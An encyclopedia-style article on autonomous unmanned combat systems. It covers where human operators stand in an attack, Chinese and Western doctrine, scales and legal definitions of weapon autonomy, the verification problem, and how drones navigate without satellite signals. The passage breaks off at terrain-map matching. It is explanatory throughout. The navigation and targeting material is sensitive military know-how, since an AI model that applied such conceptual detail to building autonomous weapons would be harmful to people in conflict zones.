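# Autonomous unmanned combat systems: unmanned platforms under human supervision

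## Unmanned platforms and the people who operate them

An unmanned combat system is a weapon system whose vehicle carries no crew. The vehicle can be an aircraft, a ground vehicle, a boat or a submersible. People elsewhere give it a task, monitor it and are responsible for the result. RoboticLab's *Unmanned aerial vehicles* notes that one of the first uses of pilotless aircraft was target practice, in which gunners fired at them as stand-ins for enemy aircraft. By the end of 2025, Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than eighty percent of the enemy targets destroyed in Ukraine, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

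Much of the debate about these weapons concerns how much of an attack the machine carries out alone. The usual term is autonomy, a system's ability to perform a given function without human input while it does so. The term applies to individual functions rather than whole vehicles, so an aircraft may hold its course autonomously and still depend on a person to pick its target.

### The parts of the system

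The vehicle is only one part of the system. The Chinese survey *无人机系统与人工智能* (“Unmanned Aircraft System and Artificial Intelligence”) uses “unmanned aerial vehicle” only for the reusable aircraft with its engine and autopilot, and “unmanned aircraft system” for the larger arrangement that performs the task. “Platform” is the general word for the vehicle, whether it operates on land, at sea or in the air.

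The platform carries sensors (typically cameras, thermal imagers or radar), a weapon and an onboard computer. The computer runs the autopilot, which keeps the vehicle stable and on course, and may also run software that searches the sensor images for targets. A data link, by direct radio or satellite, carries pictures and position reports to a control station and commands back to the platform. The station can be a cabin full of screens or one soldier's handheld controller. Its crew steer the vehicle, work the sensors and release the weapon, while technicians launch, recover and repair the platform. According to *有人/无人机智能协同*, a review of teamwork between crewed and unmanned aircraft by Lü, Ran and colleagues (吕, 冉, 2024), ground operators still do most of the controlling, and some drones need two or more operators.

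A real operation needs more people than this list includes, among them the staff who run satellites, ground stations and ships. A July 2021 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, argued that unmanned forces cannot locate or strike anything precisely without the reconnaissance, navigation and target identification that these provide.

Unmanned platforms differ in whether they can be reused and how closely a crew controls them. A remotely piloted aircraft, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper or the Chinese GJ-2, takes off, fires and returns under a crew's control. A one-way attack drone carries its explosive into the target and is destroyed in the attack. The cheapest cost about $400, and Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy millions of them. A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears, then destroys itself in the attack. Israel's Harpy, for example,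 homes in on radar transmitters.

Uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters are called collaborative combat aircraft. The manufacturer BAE Systems calls them “loyal wingmen” that take on the most dangerous roles, and advertises “meaningful human command and control retained throughout”. To keep formation, they need speed, altitude and agility close to a fighter's, according to PLA Daily (2023), which also judged the autonomy of current unmanned platforms to be low. China has also paired fighters with slower uncrewed aircraft. In August 2023, Global Times reported joint training by one GJ-2 and two J-16 fighters.

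Armed ground vehicles carry guns or explosives where infantry would otherwise go. In late 2025 Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days, with operators at a safe distance and soldiers reloading the machines every 48 hours. Unmanned boats and submersibles do similar work at sea. *海上无人系统发展及关键技术研究* (Qiu 邱, Meng 孟 and colleagues, 2023) describes them as an important component of future warfare. Sea water blocks most radio signals, so a submersible spends much of its mission out of contact with its operators.

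### “Platform unmanned, system manned”

Chinese military writing sums up this arrangement as "platform unmanned, system manned" (平台无人、系统有人). A variant for aircraft is "no one aboard, people in the system" (机上无人、系统有人). Who coined either phrase is unknown. The earliest firmly dated use is of the aircraft variant. Zhao Xu (赵煦, 2017), an air force engineer, used it in the first sentence of *走向智能自主的无人机控制技术* ("Towards intelligent and autonomous drone control technology"), a foreword to a journal issue on drone control. He put the phrase in quotation marks and did not explain it, so it was presumably familiar to his readers and is probably older than 2017.

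Zhao used the formula to describe the drone systems of the day, which he saw as changing fast, and not as a promise that people would stay in charge. He wanted the aircraft itself to judge how to carry out its task, and he expected this to transform an architecture centred on the ground station. He named full autonomy as the ultimate goal.

Other Chinese authors differ on where people should be placed. Iida (飯田, 2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a Japanese study of the debate inside the People's Liberation Army (PLA), found an expectation that unmanned machines would fight at the front while people withdrew to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. The July 2021 article in PLA Daily predicted that people's work in the combat loop would shrink greatly, but expected mixed crewed and unmanned forces to remain the most effective for a long time. An earlier PLA Daily article (2020)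 warned of the same tendency, saying that human supervision, from tactics up to strategy, might weaken greatly or disappear. The formula requires people in the system but does not specify what they do there, so a system whose only people sit in a campaign headquarters would still satisfy it.

Western analysts make a related point about staffing. Elsa Kania, in The Strategy Bridge's *The Human Factor in the “Unmanned” Systems of the People's Liberation Army*, wrote that most larger drones, such as the American Predator, often require more people than a typical crewed aircraft. She relied on a 2016 article by Robert Hoffman, Timothy Cullen and John Hawley, and credited the analyst Paul Scharre with the distinction between “unmanned” and “uninhabited”, the second being more accurate for an aircraft with an empty cockpit and a large staff behind it. Her staffing claim could be checked aircraft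 by aircraft, whereas the Chinese phrase is closer to a definition. The claim concerns large aircraft, so it does not show that a $400 one-way drone needs a comparable crew.

Kania's essay also describes how the PLA built up its own drone crews. The PLA's first course for drone operators and technicians began in 1994 at the Army Artillery Academy. One master sergeant, Ju Xiaocheng, taught an estimated 80 percent of the force's drone specialists. Some air force pilots, including Li Hao, moved to the control station when their flying careers ended. As late as the mid-2000s, instruction often relied on a single person's experience because the PLA lacked standard regulations.

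### One attack, and where the person stands

Military texts break an attack into steps. A March 2021 article in PLA Daily listed four for a precision strike: find and identify, track, strike, and assess the effect, with command and control running through all of them. The list has no separate step for deciding. The argument over autonomy is mostly about the decision, so it is clearer to give it its own step: find, identify, decide, engage, and assess.

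For example, an armed aircraft might patrol a road in search of a mobile missile launcher. Its sensors detect a warm object the size of a vehicle (find). Software or a person compares the object with what a launcher looks like and concludes that it is a launcher, not a lorry (identify). Software or a person then decides whether to attack, which also depends on who is nearby and what the orders allow (decide). The aircraft fires at that one target (engage). Its sensors then record what the weapon did (assess). A one-way drone cannot perform this last step, so another platform has to do it.

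With a human *in the loop*, the machine may find and identify the launcher by itself, but it cannot attack until an operator has looked at the image and approved. If the operator refuses or does not respond, no attack takes place.

With a human *on the loop*, the machine signals that it is about to attack and proceeds unless the supervisor watching it halts the attack. The intervention window is the time between that warning and the last moment at which a person can stop the attack.

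With a human *out of the loop*, the last human decision comes before launch, when someone sets the area, the kind of target and perhaps a time limit. After that nobody can intervene, so human silence indicates neither approval nor refusal.

An operator who does not respond may agree with the machine, or may be hesitating, looking at another screen, cut off by a broken link or dead. The machine receives no signal in any of these cases, so it does not attack if the operator is in the loop and must approve the attack, but does attack if the operator is on the loop and can only veto it. Moving the operator from in the loop to on the loop therefore changes the outcome mainly when the operator is least able to exercise judgement.

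Weapons do not always fit neatly into one of these positions. For example, some one-way drones have last-mile autonomy, which is software that steers the drone through the final part of an attack on a target that a person has already designated. A human was in the loop to approve the attack, but nobody can call the drone back if the link fails in the last seconds.

A person can also be in the loop only nominally. Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and people validate the targets before anyone fires. At that rate, the software identifies more than one asset a minute. The Cipher Brief asks when exhausted staff begin to approve targets they cannot meaningfully re-examine, and prefers to describe a continuum between human control and machine autonomy. The question is fair, but a continuum can obscure the one sharp difference, which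 is whether the weapon needs a person's approval before it fires.

### Objections to the loop

Some researchers would drop the "human in the loop" metaphor altogether. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase mostly serves to make automated decision systems sound safe. They use the title word for choosing language that puts a system in the best possible light, a practice they compare to "greenwashing".

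Wilson and colleagues think that the loop metaphor blurs being informed with being in control, and that describing a person as in, on or next to the loop conveys little about what the person can see, when the person can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. Their argument starts from engineering control loops, in which information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machinery. An early diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues extends such a loop to include a person who monitors a remote machine and can take it over, and that person really is in a loop. A decision system, however, gathers data from many places and produces a verdict that does not normally travel back to each source. People also speak of keeping a colleague "in the loop" when they mean keeping the colleague informed, without expecting the colleague to act.

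A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. The studies were not specifically about weapons, and they measured performance, not responsibility, but they are evidence against treating a person's presence as a safeguard in itself.

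The objection applies more strongly to some military systems than to others. Targeting software such as Avengers is the kind of decision system that Wilson and colleagues have in mind, because it produces a list for people to check. A remotely piloted aircraft is much closer to Sheridan's diagram. Its operator receives pictures over the link, sends commands back, and sees their effects in the next pictures, so "loop" is a literal description, at least while the link works.

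A second reason to keep the terms is that Wilson and colleagues themselves say the designer of a decision system should ask whether the machine acts unless halted or needs a positive instruction from a person. In the weapons debate, the first arrangement is called "on the loop" and the second "in the loop". The terms are useful for stating the default, but they mislead when someone offers them as proof that the person understood the target or had time to think.

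### Why armed forces move people onto the loop

Armed forces give three main reasons for letting a person supervise attacks instead of approving each one: jamming, speed and a shortage of operators.

A weapon that must wait for human approval is useless once the enemy jams its communications link. Chinese analysts whose writings appear in CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025) describe drone swarms as fragile for this reason, since they depend on satellite communications and data links that nobody can guarantee in wartime. But a supervisor needs the same link to stop an attack, so if jamming cuts it, a human on the loop is in practice out of the loop, and the attack continues unsupervised. The risk of jamming alone is therefore an argument not for supervised autonomy but for either weapons that nobody controls after launch or last-mile autonomy, where a person chooses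 the target before the link fails. According to The Cipher Brief, most armed forces have so far chosen the more cautious option. Full autonomy remains rare, and software mainly handles terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance.

Zhao and Su (2024), in *Dominating the Battlefield*, a translated article from the Chinese navy's newspaper, argue that important targets appear suddenly and briefly, and that an intelligent platform could act on “operational authority given beforehand” without the delay of consulting a command post in the rear. Their example only weakly supports this claim. They cite the American strike that killed the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, in which an MQ-9 had arrived over Baghdad in advance. They class the MQ-9 as only “semi-intelligent”, and its remote crew, who had good intelligence, were fast enough to carry out the strike.

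Speed matters more in defence against a mass of incoming weapons. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy Russian drones without a person approving each target, because waiting for approval during a saturation attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, allows supervised systems for time-critical defence, notably to protect fixed installations and vehicles or ships under mass attack. A mistaken target is also less likely to be a civilian when a weapon attacks drones in flight than when it hunts people or vehicles on the ground.

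Ukraine is short of drone operators because the work is dangerous and the army lacks troops. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to seventy percent of its drone operators in a single week, as Russia's Rubicon unit hunted them behind the front. Front-line units work at fifty to sixty percent of authorised strength, and the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that 200,000 troops are absent without leave. He wants to take drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous.

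Remote operation keeps operators out of danger while letting them approve every attack, even from hundreds of kilometres away. It doesn't reduce the number of operators needed, because each drone in action still occupies one. An army needs fewer operators only when one person supervises several machines at once, and the more machines there are, the harder it becomes to approve each attack separately. Kania found Chinese theorists adopting the distinction between humans "in the loop" and "on the loop" for this kind of work, including in a patent for a system that lets one person control several drones.

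## What counts as autonomy in a combat system

When people move from in the loop to on the loop, the machine does more of the attack itself. Governments and engineers disagree about how much it must do before the weapon counts as autonomous, and the answer determines which weapons the rules on autonomy cover.

### Automatic and autonomous

An automatic device responds to a given input in a fixed way. A thermostat is automatic, and so is an anti-tank mine that explodes when a heavy enough vehicle presses on it. An autonomous system is usually said to receive a goal and work out how to reach it in circumstances that its designers did not list individually, as when a drone plans a new route around a storm. In *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002), Bruce Clough, an engineer at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, wrote that an automatic system does exactly what its program dictates, whereas an autonomous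 one has a choice to make.

But a route planner also follows its program. Given the same map and weather, it may produce the same route every time. It seems to choose because observers can't easily predict the route, so whether a system counts as automatic or autonomous depends on what the observer knows.

British doctrine once defined autonomy much more narrowly. The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) reserved "autonomous" for a machine that understands higher-level intent, and used "automated" for one that follows predefined rules with predictable results. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised this definition as out of step with those of other governments. The Phalanx, an American gun that defends warships at close range, finds incoming missiles by radar and can fire at them without an order from the crew. The British doctrine would class it as automated because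 it follows rules, but US policy treats such a gun as an autonomous weapon under human supervision because no person picks the target.

International talks have moved towards the American approach, in which it doesn't matter how sophisticated the software is. According to a UN transcript, when negotiators discussed a draft definition, Nigeria's delegate praised it as functional and technologically neutral. Outlook India points out that a weapon can have some autonomy in targeting without sophisticated AI, and that a drone that uses AI only to navigate through jamming is not an autonomous weapon.

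### Scales of autonomy

Since the 1970s engineers have tried to measure autonomy on a scale instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater robots. It has ten levels, usually cited in a later, simplified wording. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own. It always informs the person at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

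For weapons, the important step is from level 5 (human in the loop) to level 6 (human on the loop). Levels 7 to 10 all leave the human out of the loop and differ mainly in what the computer reports afterwards, which may help an investigator but comes too late to stop a mistaken strike.

A single level of autonomy describes only one decision, but a combat system involves several. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, rates four functions separately from low to high: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These correspond roughly to finding, identifying, deciding and engaging. Ukraine's Avengers software would rate high for acquiring and analysing information but low for choosing and acting, which it leaves to people. A Phalanx in automatic mode would rate high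 on all four.

Parasuraman and his colleagues also advised designers using the model to look first at how automation affects people's workload, awareness of the situation and tendency to become complacent, and then at how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Where the consequences would be serious, they were wary of automating the choice of action, except in emergencies that leave people no time to respond, such as when a nuclear reactor must be shut down automatically. Armed forces make much the same argument for automatic defence against a mass of incoming missiles. The argument is weaker for automating an attack on a parked vehicle, because a few more seconds usually make little difference.

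Clough's 2002 paper set out the Air Force Research Laboratory's scale of autonomous control levels, which ranks aircraft by what they can do on their own. The scale runs from 0, for a remotely piloted vehicle, to 10, for full autonomy. An aircraft at level 1 flies a mission that people planned in advance. Around levels 3 and 4 it copes with faults and unexpected events, at levels 5 and 6 it coordinates and then cooperates with other vehicles, and at levels 7 to 9 it understands more and more of the wider battle.

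Laboratories can use this scale to judge progress towards more capable aircraft, but it is a poor guide to who decides on the use of force. A lone drone that attacks the first radar it detects could rank below a group of unarmed survey drones that divide an area among themselves, because the attacking drone does not cooperate with other vehicles and needs little understanding of the battle.

The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems framework (ALFUS), which a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed from 2003, rates a system on three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from people. A ship's gun in automatic mode is highly independent, but its mission is simple and it usually works over open water. A drone that searches a village for armoured vehicles may be just as independent, but it works among civilian traffic,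 trees and walls. The two would score the same on a scale of human involvement, although the drone is much more likely to hit the wrong thing. The ALFUS ratings show this difference as long as users report all three. Combining them into one overall score requires a judgement, which no measurement can settle, about how much independence from people should count relative to difficult terrain.

### The argument over levels

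In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy, mainly because they focus attention on the computer when the result depends on how the computer and people work together. The board also noted that one system can perform several functions at once with different degrees of human involvement, and that the mix changes during a mission. A drone might fly itself to an area, hand control to an operator for the attack, and fly itself home, so no single level would describe the whole mission. The Defense Department was also spending time and money on reconciling competing definitions. Instead of using levels, the board proposed that designers state which decisions they give to the computer and which to people, at which stage of the mission and at what level of command, and what they trade away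 by doing so.

This is good advice for people who design a system, but buyers and regulators need categories, because a contract, an approval procedure or a treaty has to specify which weapons it covers. In November 2012, four months after the board's report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which classified weapons as autonomous or semi-autonomous and set approval requirements based on that classification. Such categories do not require general agreement on what autonomy is, although the lack of agreement still causes friction. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the American definitions rather than replacing them.

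The two positions are more compatible than they look. The directive's categories depend on whether a person selects the target, not on how autonomous the whole vehicle is, and the board also wanted designers to state who makes each decision. The board's objection is strongest against scales that average everything into one figure and weak against a rule about a single function.

A rule about a single function can still miss dangerous systems. Conn et al. (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, point out that few people object to a robot that plans its own path, while many object to facial recognition that picks out human targets. They also warn that software that only advises people may not count as an autonomous weapon but may still lead to many more civilian deaths. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*,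 want people to specify which type of system they are debating, and distinguish last-mile targeting from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement.

### Three definitions

The current Directive 3000.09, dated January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that a supervisor can override. The 2012 version used "human operator", but according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026), dropping "human" changes nothing because the directive defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track those targets and steer itself into them.

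According to Outlook India, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that, "once activated, can select and apply force to targets without further human intervention". Their sensors detect features such as heat, shape or speed, and software compares these with a stored description called the target profile. In its 2021 position paper, the ICRC wrote that the person who activates such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

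The UN definition comes from a group of government experts who work by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group adopted its final report early on 5 September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Paragraph 25 of the report, which characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems, went through many drafts. The December 2025 version, in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), defined such a system as a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The June 2026 draft kept the three verbs. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated further suggestions for the paragraph on 31 August, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

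A few hours before the report was adopted, in den Bosch read into the record how the group understood the paragraph, according to an unofficial UN transcript. He said the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph, so a weapon's purpose or primary function does not matter. He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on either. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people have set only a category of targets and the machine decides which objects belong to it. This does not apply if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves chosen a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation.

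The negotiators kept working on the report that evening, and Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Reuters, in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, that the text had lost much of its substance in the last hours. The chair's statement is therefore a guide to the paragraph as it stood shortly before adoption, and the final wording may differ. The report is non-binding. In November 2026 the convention's members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument but left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

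The three definitions agree on clear cases. They all exclude a remotely piloted aircraft whose crew choose each target, but cover Israel's radar-hunting Harpy and a ship's gun in automatic mode, even with a supervisor beside the gun.

The directive and the UN text begin to diverge when a weapon can do more than its users intend. Suppose a drone's software can pick targets, but the army that owns it orders operators to mark every target by hand. Under the directive, the drone's ability to select targets suggests that it is "autonomous", while the army's intention suggests that it is "semi-autonomous". The chair reads the UN text as classifying a weapon by its ability. Taken literally, that reading would class a Phalanx as autonomous even while its crew run it manually.

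Groups of targets are another difficult case. If an officer picks out one column of tanks and the weapon selects which tank to hit, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive. The UN text, as the chair explained it, treats the column as chosen by people. The ICRC's wording could still cover this weapon, because nobody chose the individual tank. If the officer instead orders an attack on any tank in a valley, the weapon is autonomous under all three.

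The definitions also differ on mines. The ICRC has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while the directive excludes them from its scope. Under the UN drafts, an autonomous weapon must identify, select and engage its target, and a pressure fuse probably does not identify anything.

That third verb caused a long dispute. The experts dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Varella (2025) records in *Make It or Break It* that delegates spent part of the session between those dates on new ICRC wording for these functions. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argued against the verb in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). He wrote that identification is divided between people and the machine. People choose the type of target, build the profile and set how close a match must be, and the weapon then compares what it detects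 with that profile. If a weapon must perform all three functions alone to count as autonomous, a government could cite a nominal human role in identification to claim that its weapon falls outside the definition. Sari preferred "select and engage", treating identification as part of selection. By contrast, the ICRC, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the July version of the draft's paragraph 25 workable and principled, and urged governments not to narrow it.

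China used a much narrower definition in a 2018 paper for the same talks. It listed several features of autonomous weapons, including that nobody could terminate the device once it had started and that it could learn and expand its abilities beyond human expectations. This definition excludes every weapon with a working stop button, which covers nearly everything in service, so a government can support a ban on autonomous weapons defined this way and give up very little.

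### Four systems, function by function

The table shows who performs each function in four typical systems. "Select" means deciding to attack a particular object, and "abort" means stopping an attack that has begun.

| Function | Remotely piloted aircraft | Drone with last-mile autonomy | Ship's close-in gun, automatic mode | Drone sent to find its own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Crew set the course, autopilot holds it | Operator flies most of the way, software steers the last part | Not applicable: the gun travels with a crewed ship | Software, within an area that people set |
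| Search | Crew, by camera | Operator, by camera | Radar and software | Sensors and software |
| Identify | Crew, sometimes with software prompts | Operator | Software, from speed and path | Software, from a stored profile |
| Select | Crew | Operator marks the target | Software | Software |
| Engage | Crew release the weapon | Software, once the operator commits it | Software | Software |
| Abort | Crew, for as long as the weapon allows | Operator, while the link lasts | Supervisor, if quick enough | Supervisor if there is a link, otherwise only the software |

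The legal category depends largely on the "select" row. A drone can navigate and steer itself into a target and still fall outside all three definitions if a person chose the target. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described a new interceptor that carries out much of an interception by itself. It still belongs in the last-mile column because an operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, according to Outlook India.

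People still contribute where the table lists "Software". For the Harpy, according to Sari's Lieber Institute article, people decided beforehand that hostile air-defence radars were legitimate targets and compiled the library of their signals. The weapon finds a particular transmitter, checks its signal against the library, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon, does more itself. Before the strike, its software learns what types of target look like, and it then compares them with what its camera sees. Its users set the policy on attacking secondary targets.

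The same machine can serve as a last-mile drone, for which an operator finds and selects the target, or as a drone that does this itself. Both need an airframe, a camera, an onboard computer and an explosive charge. Once an operator has marked a truck, the software only has to keep track of it as the view changes. A drone that finds its own target also needs software that can recognise an unmarked truck. This is harder, and field results for tracking do not show that a drone can do it well. But it does not require a different camera, and a computer powerful enough for tracking may also be powerful enough for recognition. The difference between the two drones can then be a software update, or a setting that the user changes before launch.

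### Telling the categories apart from outside

Inspectors under the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow could count missiles and launchers. Autonomy is harder to verify, because an inspector who opens a drone's casing can find the same camera and processor whether the drone is autonomous or remotely controlled. Access to the software would reveal more, but only about the version installed that day, and the owner could install another after the inspector leaves.

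Evidence from a strike has similar limits. Film of a drone flying through jamming and hitting a vehicle does not show whether an operator marked the vehicle before the link failed. Wreckage may show what the software could do, as investigators concluded after a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, but it rarely shows what an operator did at a distant control station. A government's denial that it used an autonomous weapon is therefore hard to prove or disprove.

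A definition based on capability makes inspection somewhat easier, because an inspector only has to establish that the installed software can select a target, not reconstruct who selected the target in a given attack. The definition is less clear about drones that would need a software update before they could select targets. Including them could bring in large numbers of ordinary drones with cameras and fast processors, but excluding them could let a government keep the update in storage until a war begins.

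Either way, inspectors would need to examine software that armed forces and manufacturers keep secret. Türkiye told the UN meeting, before the report was adopted, that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data, according to the UN transcript. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann had suggested a way to work around such secrecy in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armed forces would keep a sealed record of each engagement, including the human decision behind it, and deposit a cryptographic code computed from that record. If an investigation followed, they would release the record, and investigators could use the code to check whether it had been altered.

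Such a record could show that an operator marked a particular truck at a particular time, without revealing how the drone's software works. It would depend on governments agreeing to keep honest records, and an army could leave an attack out. For a one-way drone, the army would also have to keep the record at the control station, and the record would stop when the link failed.

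## Navigation and path planning

Software does much of the navigating in unmanned vehicles, even when a person selects every target. It estimates the vehicle's position and chooses a route to its destination. Satellite navigation makes estimating position easy. A receiver times radio signals from several satellites, such as those of the American GPS, and calculates its position to within a few metres. But the signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to make the receiver calculate a false position (spoofing). Jamming is easier to notice because the receiver stops reporting a position, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps reporting one, and the vehicle may follow it off course.

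### Inertial navigation and drift

A vehicle without satellite signals can still track its motion with accelerometers, which measure acceleration, and gyroscopes, which measure how fast it is turning. These inertial sensors use no outside signals, so an enemy cannot jam them. The vehicle's computer adds up the turns to get its orientation, uses the orientation to work out which way each acceleration points, and subtracts gravity. It then adds up the accelerations to get velocity, and the velocities to get the distance and direction from the starting point.

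If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the velocity error after t seconds is bt and the position error is ½bt². An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Calibration before launch removes most of a constant error, but the error changes as the sensor warms up and also drifts without an obvious cause.

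In most systems the gyroscopes cause more of the drift than the accelerometers. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, traced this to gravity. If the computed orientation is slightly tilted, the computer subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction, and the remainder looks like a sideways acceleration. A tilt of 0.05 degrees produces a false acceleration of 0.0086 m/s², which by the formula above gives an error of 3.9 metres after 30 seconds. (Woodman prints 7.7 metres, apparently because he left out the ½.) A constant gyroscope error makes the tilt grow, so the position error grows with the cube of time.

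Woodman also made 500 one-minute recordings of a motionless sensor unit's output. By the end of each recording, the computed position had moved 152.67 metres on average. Almost all of this movement was horizontal, as expected from a tilt error, and removing the accelerometers' noise from the data made hardly any difference. The unit was a small one designed to record human movement, and sensors have improved since 2007, so the figure does not apply to current drones, but tilt errors still cause drift in the same way.

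On long flights the position error stops growing so steeply. *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a course text from the US Air Force Test Pilot School, describes the feedback that limits it. As the computed position moves across the curved Earth, the computed direction of "down" moves with it and counteracts the original tilt. The error therefore swings back and forth about every 84.4 minutes, on top of a slower steady drift. For a constant accelerometer error, the formula ½bt² overestimates the position error by about 5 percent after ten minutes and by much more after an hour. The course instructs testers to record at least 85 minutes of flight, because the error measured in a shorter test depends mostly on where in the swing the test ended.

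### Tracking movement by camera

A camera provides a separate measure of movement. Software picks out distinctive points in the image, such as the corner of a roof, follows them from one frame to the next, and computes the camera movement that would explain their shift. One camera cannot distinguish a short movement close to the ground from a long movement high above it. The accelerometers supply the scale, and the camera limits the drift of the inertial sensors. Engineers call the combination visual-inertial odometry.

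Its error grows roughly with the distance travelled, much more slowly than a purely inertial error. Allen and Greeff (2026), in *Lights Out*, say that a typical system with one camera can drift by more than 1 to 3 percent over routes of a kilometre or more, or 20 to 60 metres in 2 kilometres. It drifts because it measures movement, not position. If the drone and the whole landscape below it were 100 metres further east, every image and accelerometer reading would be the same. The system cannot measure compass direction either, although gravity does reveal which way is down. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) shows the same effect in a drone that measures its speed with radar instead of a camera. The drone's estimates of position and heading wandered at random, and nothing in the data could correct them.

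Software can cancel the drift in a vehicle's estimated position when the vehicle returns to a place it has already seen, a step called loop closure. A drone on a one-way flight cannot use this method because it does not revisit any place along its route.

A German competition tested autonomous flight under unusually realistic conditions. The federal innovation agency, SPRIN-D, set a 9-kilometre course over an airbase in Bavaria with buildings, woods and open fields. Drones had to stay below 25 metres and could not use satellite navigation. Only three of the nine teams flew further than 100 metres autonomously. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system. On its six competition flights, of 0.9 to 1.4 kilometres, visual-inertial odometry with a compass had root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight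 to large errors, of between 8 and 53 metres. The variation matters as much as the size of the errors, since the same equipment drifted by 0.6 percent of the distance on one flight through woods and by 4 percent on another. Drift rose sharply when the mounting that protected the sensors from the motors' vibration failed.

Cameras track position less accurately without inertial sensors. Spagnolo, Dobrevski and Skočaj (2026), in *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage*, tested five systems that use a single downward-pointing camera to build a map and track their position on it. On five short flights of a consumer drone at 110 to 120 metres, the best system's average error was 0.53 percent of the route length. On three simulated routes over cities, each 57 to 84 kilometres long, the error was roughly 1 to 4 kilometres in all but one of the fifteen runs. From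 high up, the ground looks almost flat, which makes distance hard to judge, and one field or row of houses looks much like another.

Those percentages make the systems look more accurate than they are, because Spagnolo and his colleagues rotated, shifted and rescaled each computed route to fit the true one as closely as possible before measuring the error. A vehicle in flight has no known true route to use for this correction. On the other hand, the simulated flights covered each city route in 100 seconds of video, faster than any real drone would fly it, and the systems had no data from inertial sensors, which would have helped. Three of the five systems also needed far more graphics memory than a small drone usually carries, up to about 30 gigabytes.

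All these methods need visible features to track. An ordinary camera captures almost none in the dark. Open water has few fixed points, and the software can mistake moving waves for movement of the vehicle. Fresh snow covers features on the ground. *One year in a forest* (2026), which tested a ground vehicle in subarctic woodland, found that flat, featureless snow was the main cause of drift for all three visual methods it compared. Ploughed roads caused fewer problems, and the vehicle's own tracks gave a rear-facing camera something to follow, an advantage an aircraft does not have.

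In *Not Losing Your Way* (D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a drone added detail to surroundings that were too uniform by dropping markers on the floor or marking the walls. This cut the position error by about 35 percent in a corridor. In simulation, flying more slowly also made the position estimate less likely to fail completely. A reconnaissance drone over a snowfield could slow down, but it could hardly mark its whole route.

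### Matching the ground to a map

To correct the drift in its position estimate, the vehicle has to compare what it senses with a map of known positions. Cruise missiles have done this for decades by measuring the height of the ground beneath them and matching that profile to a stored elevation map.

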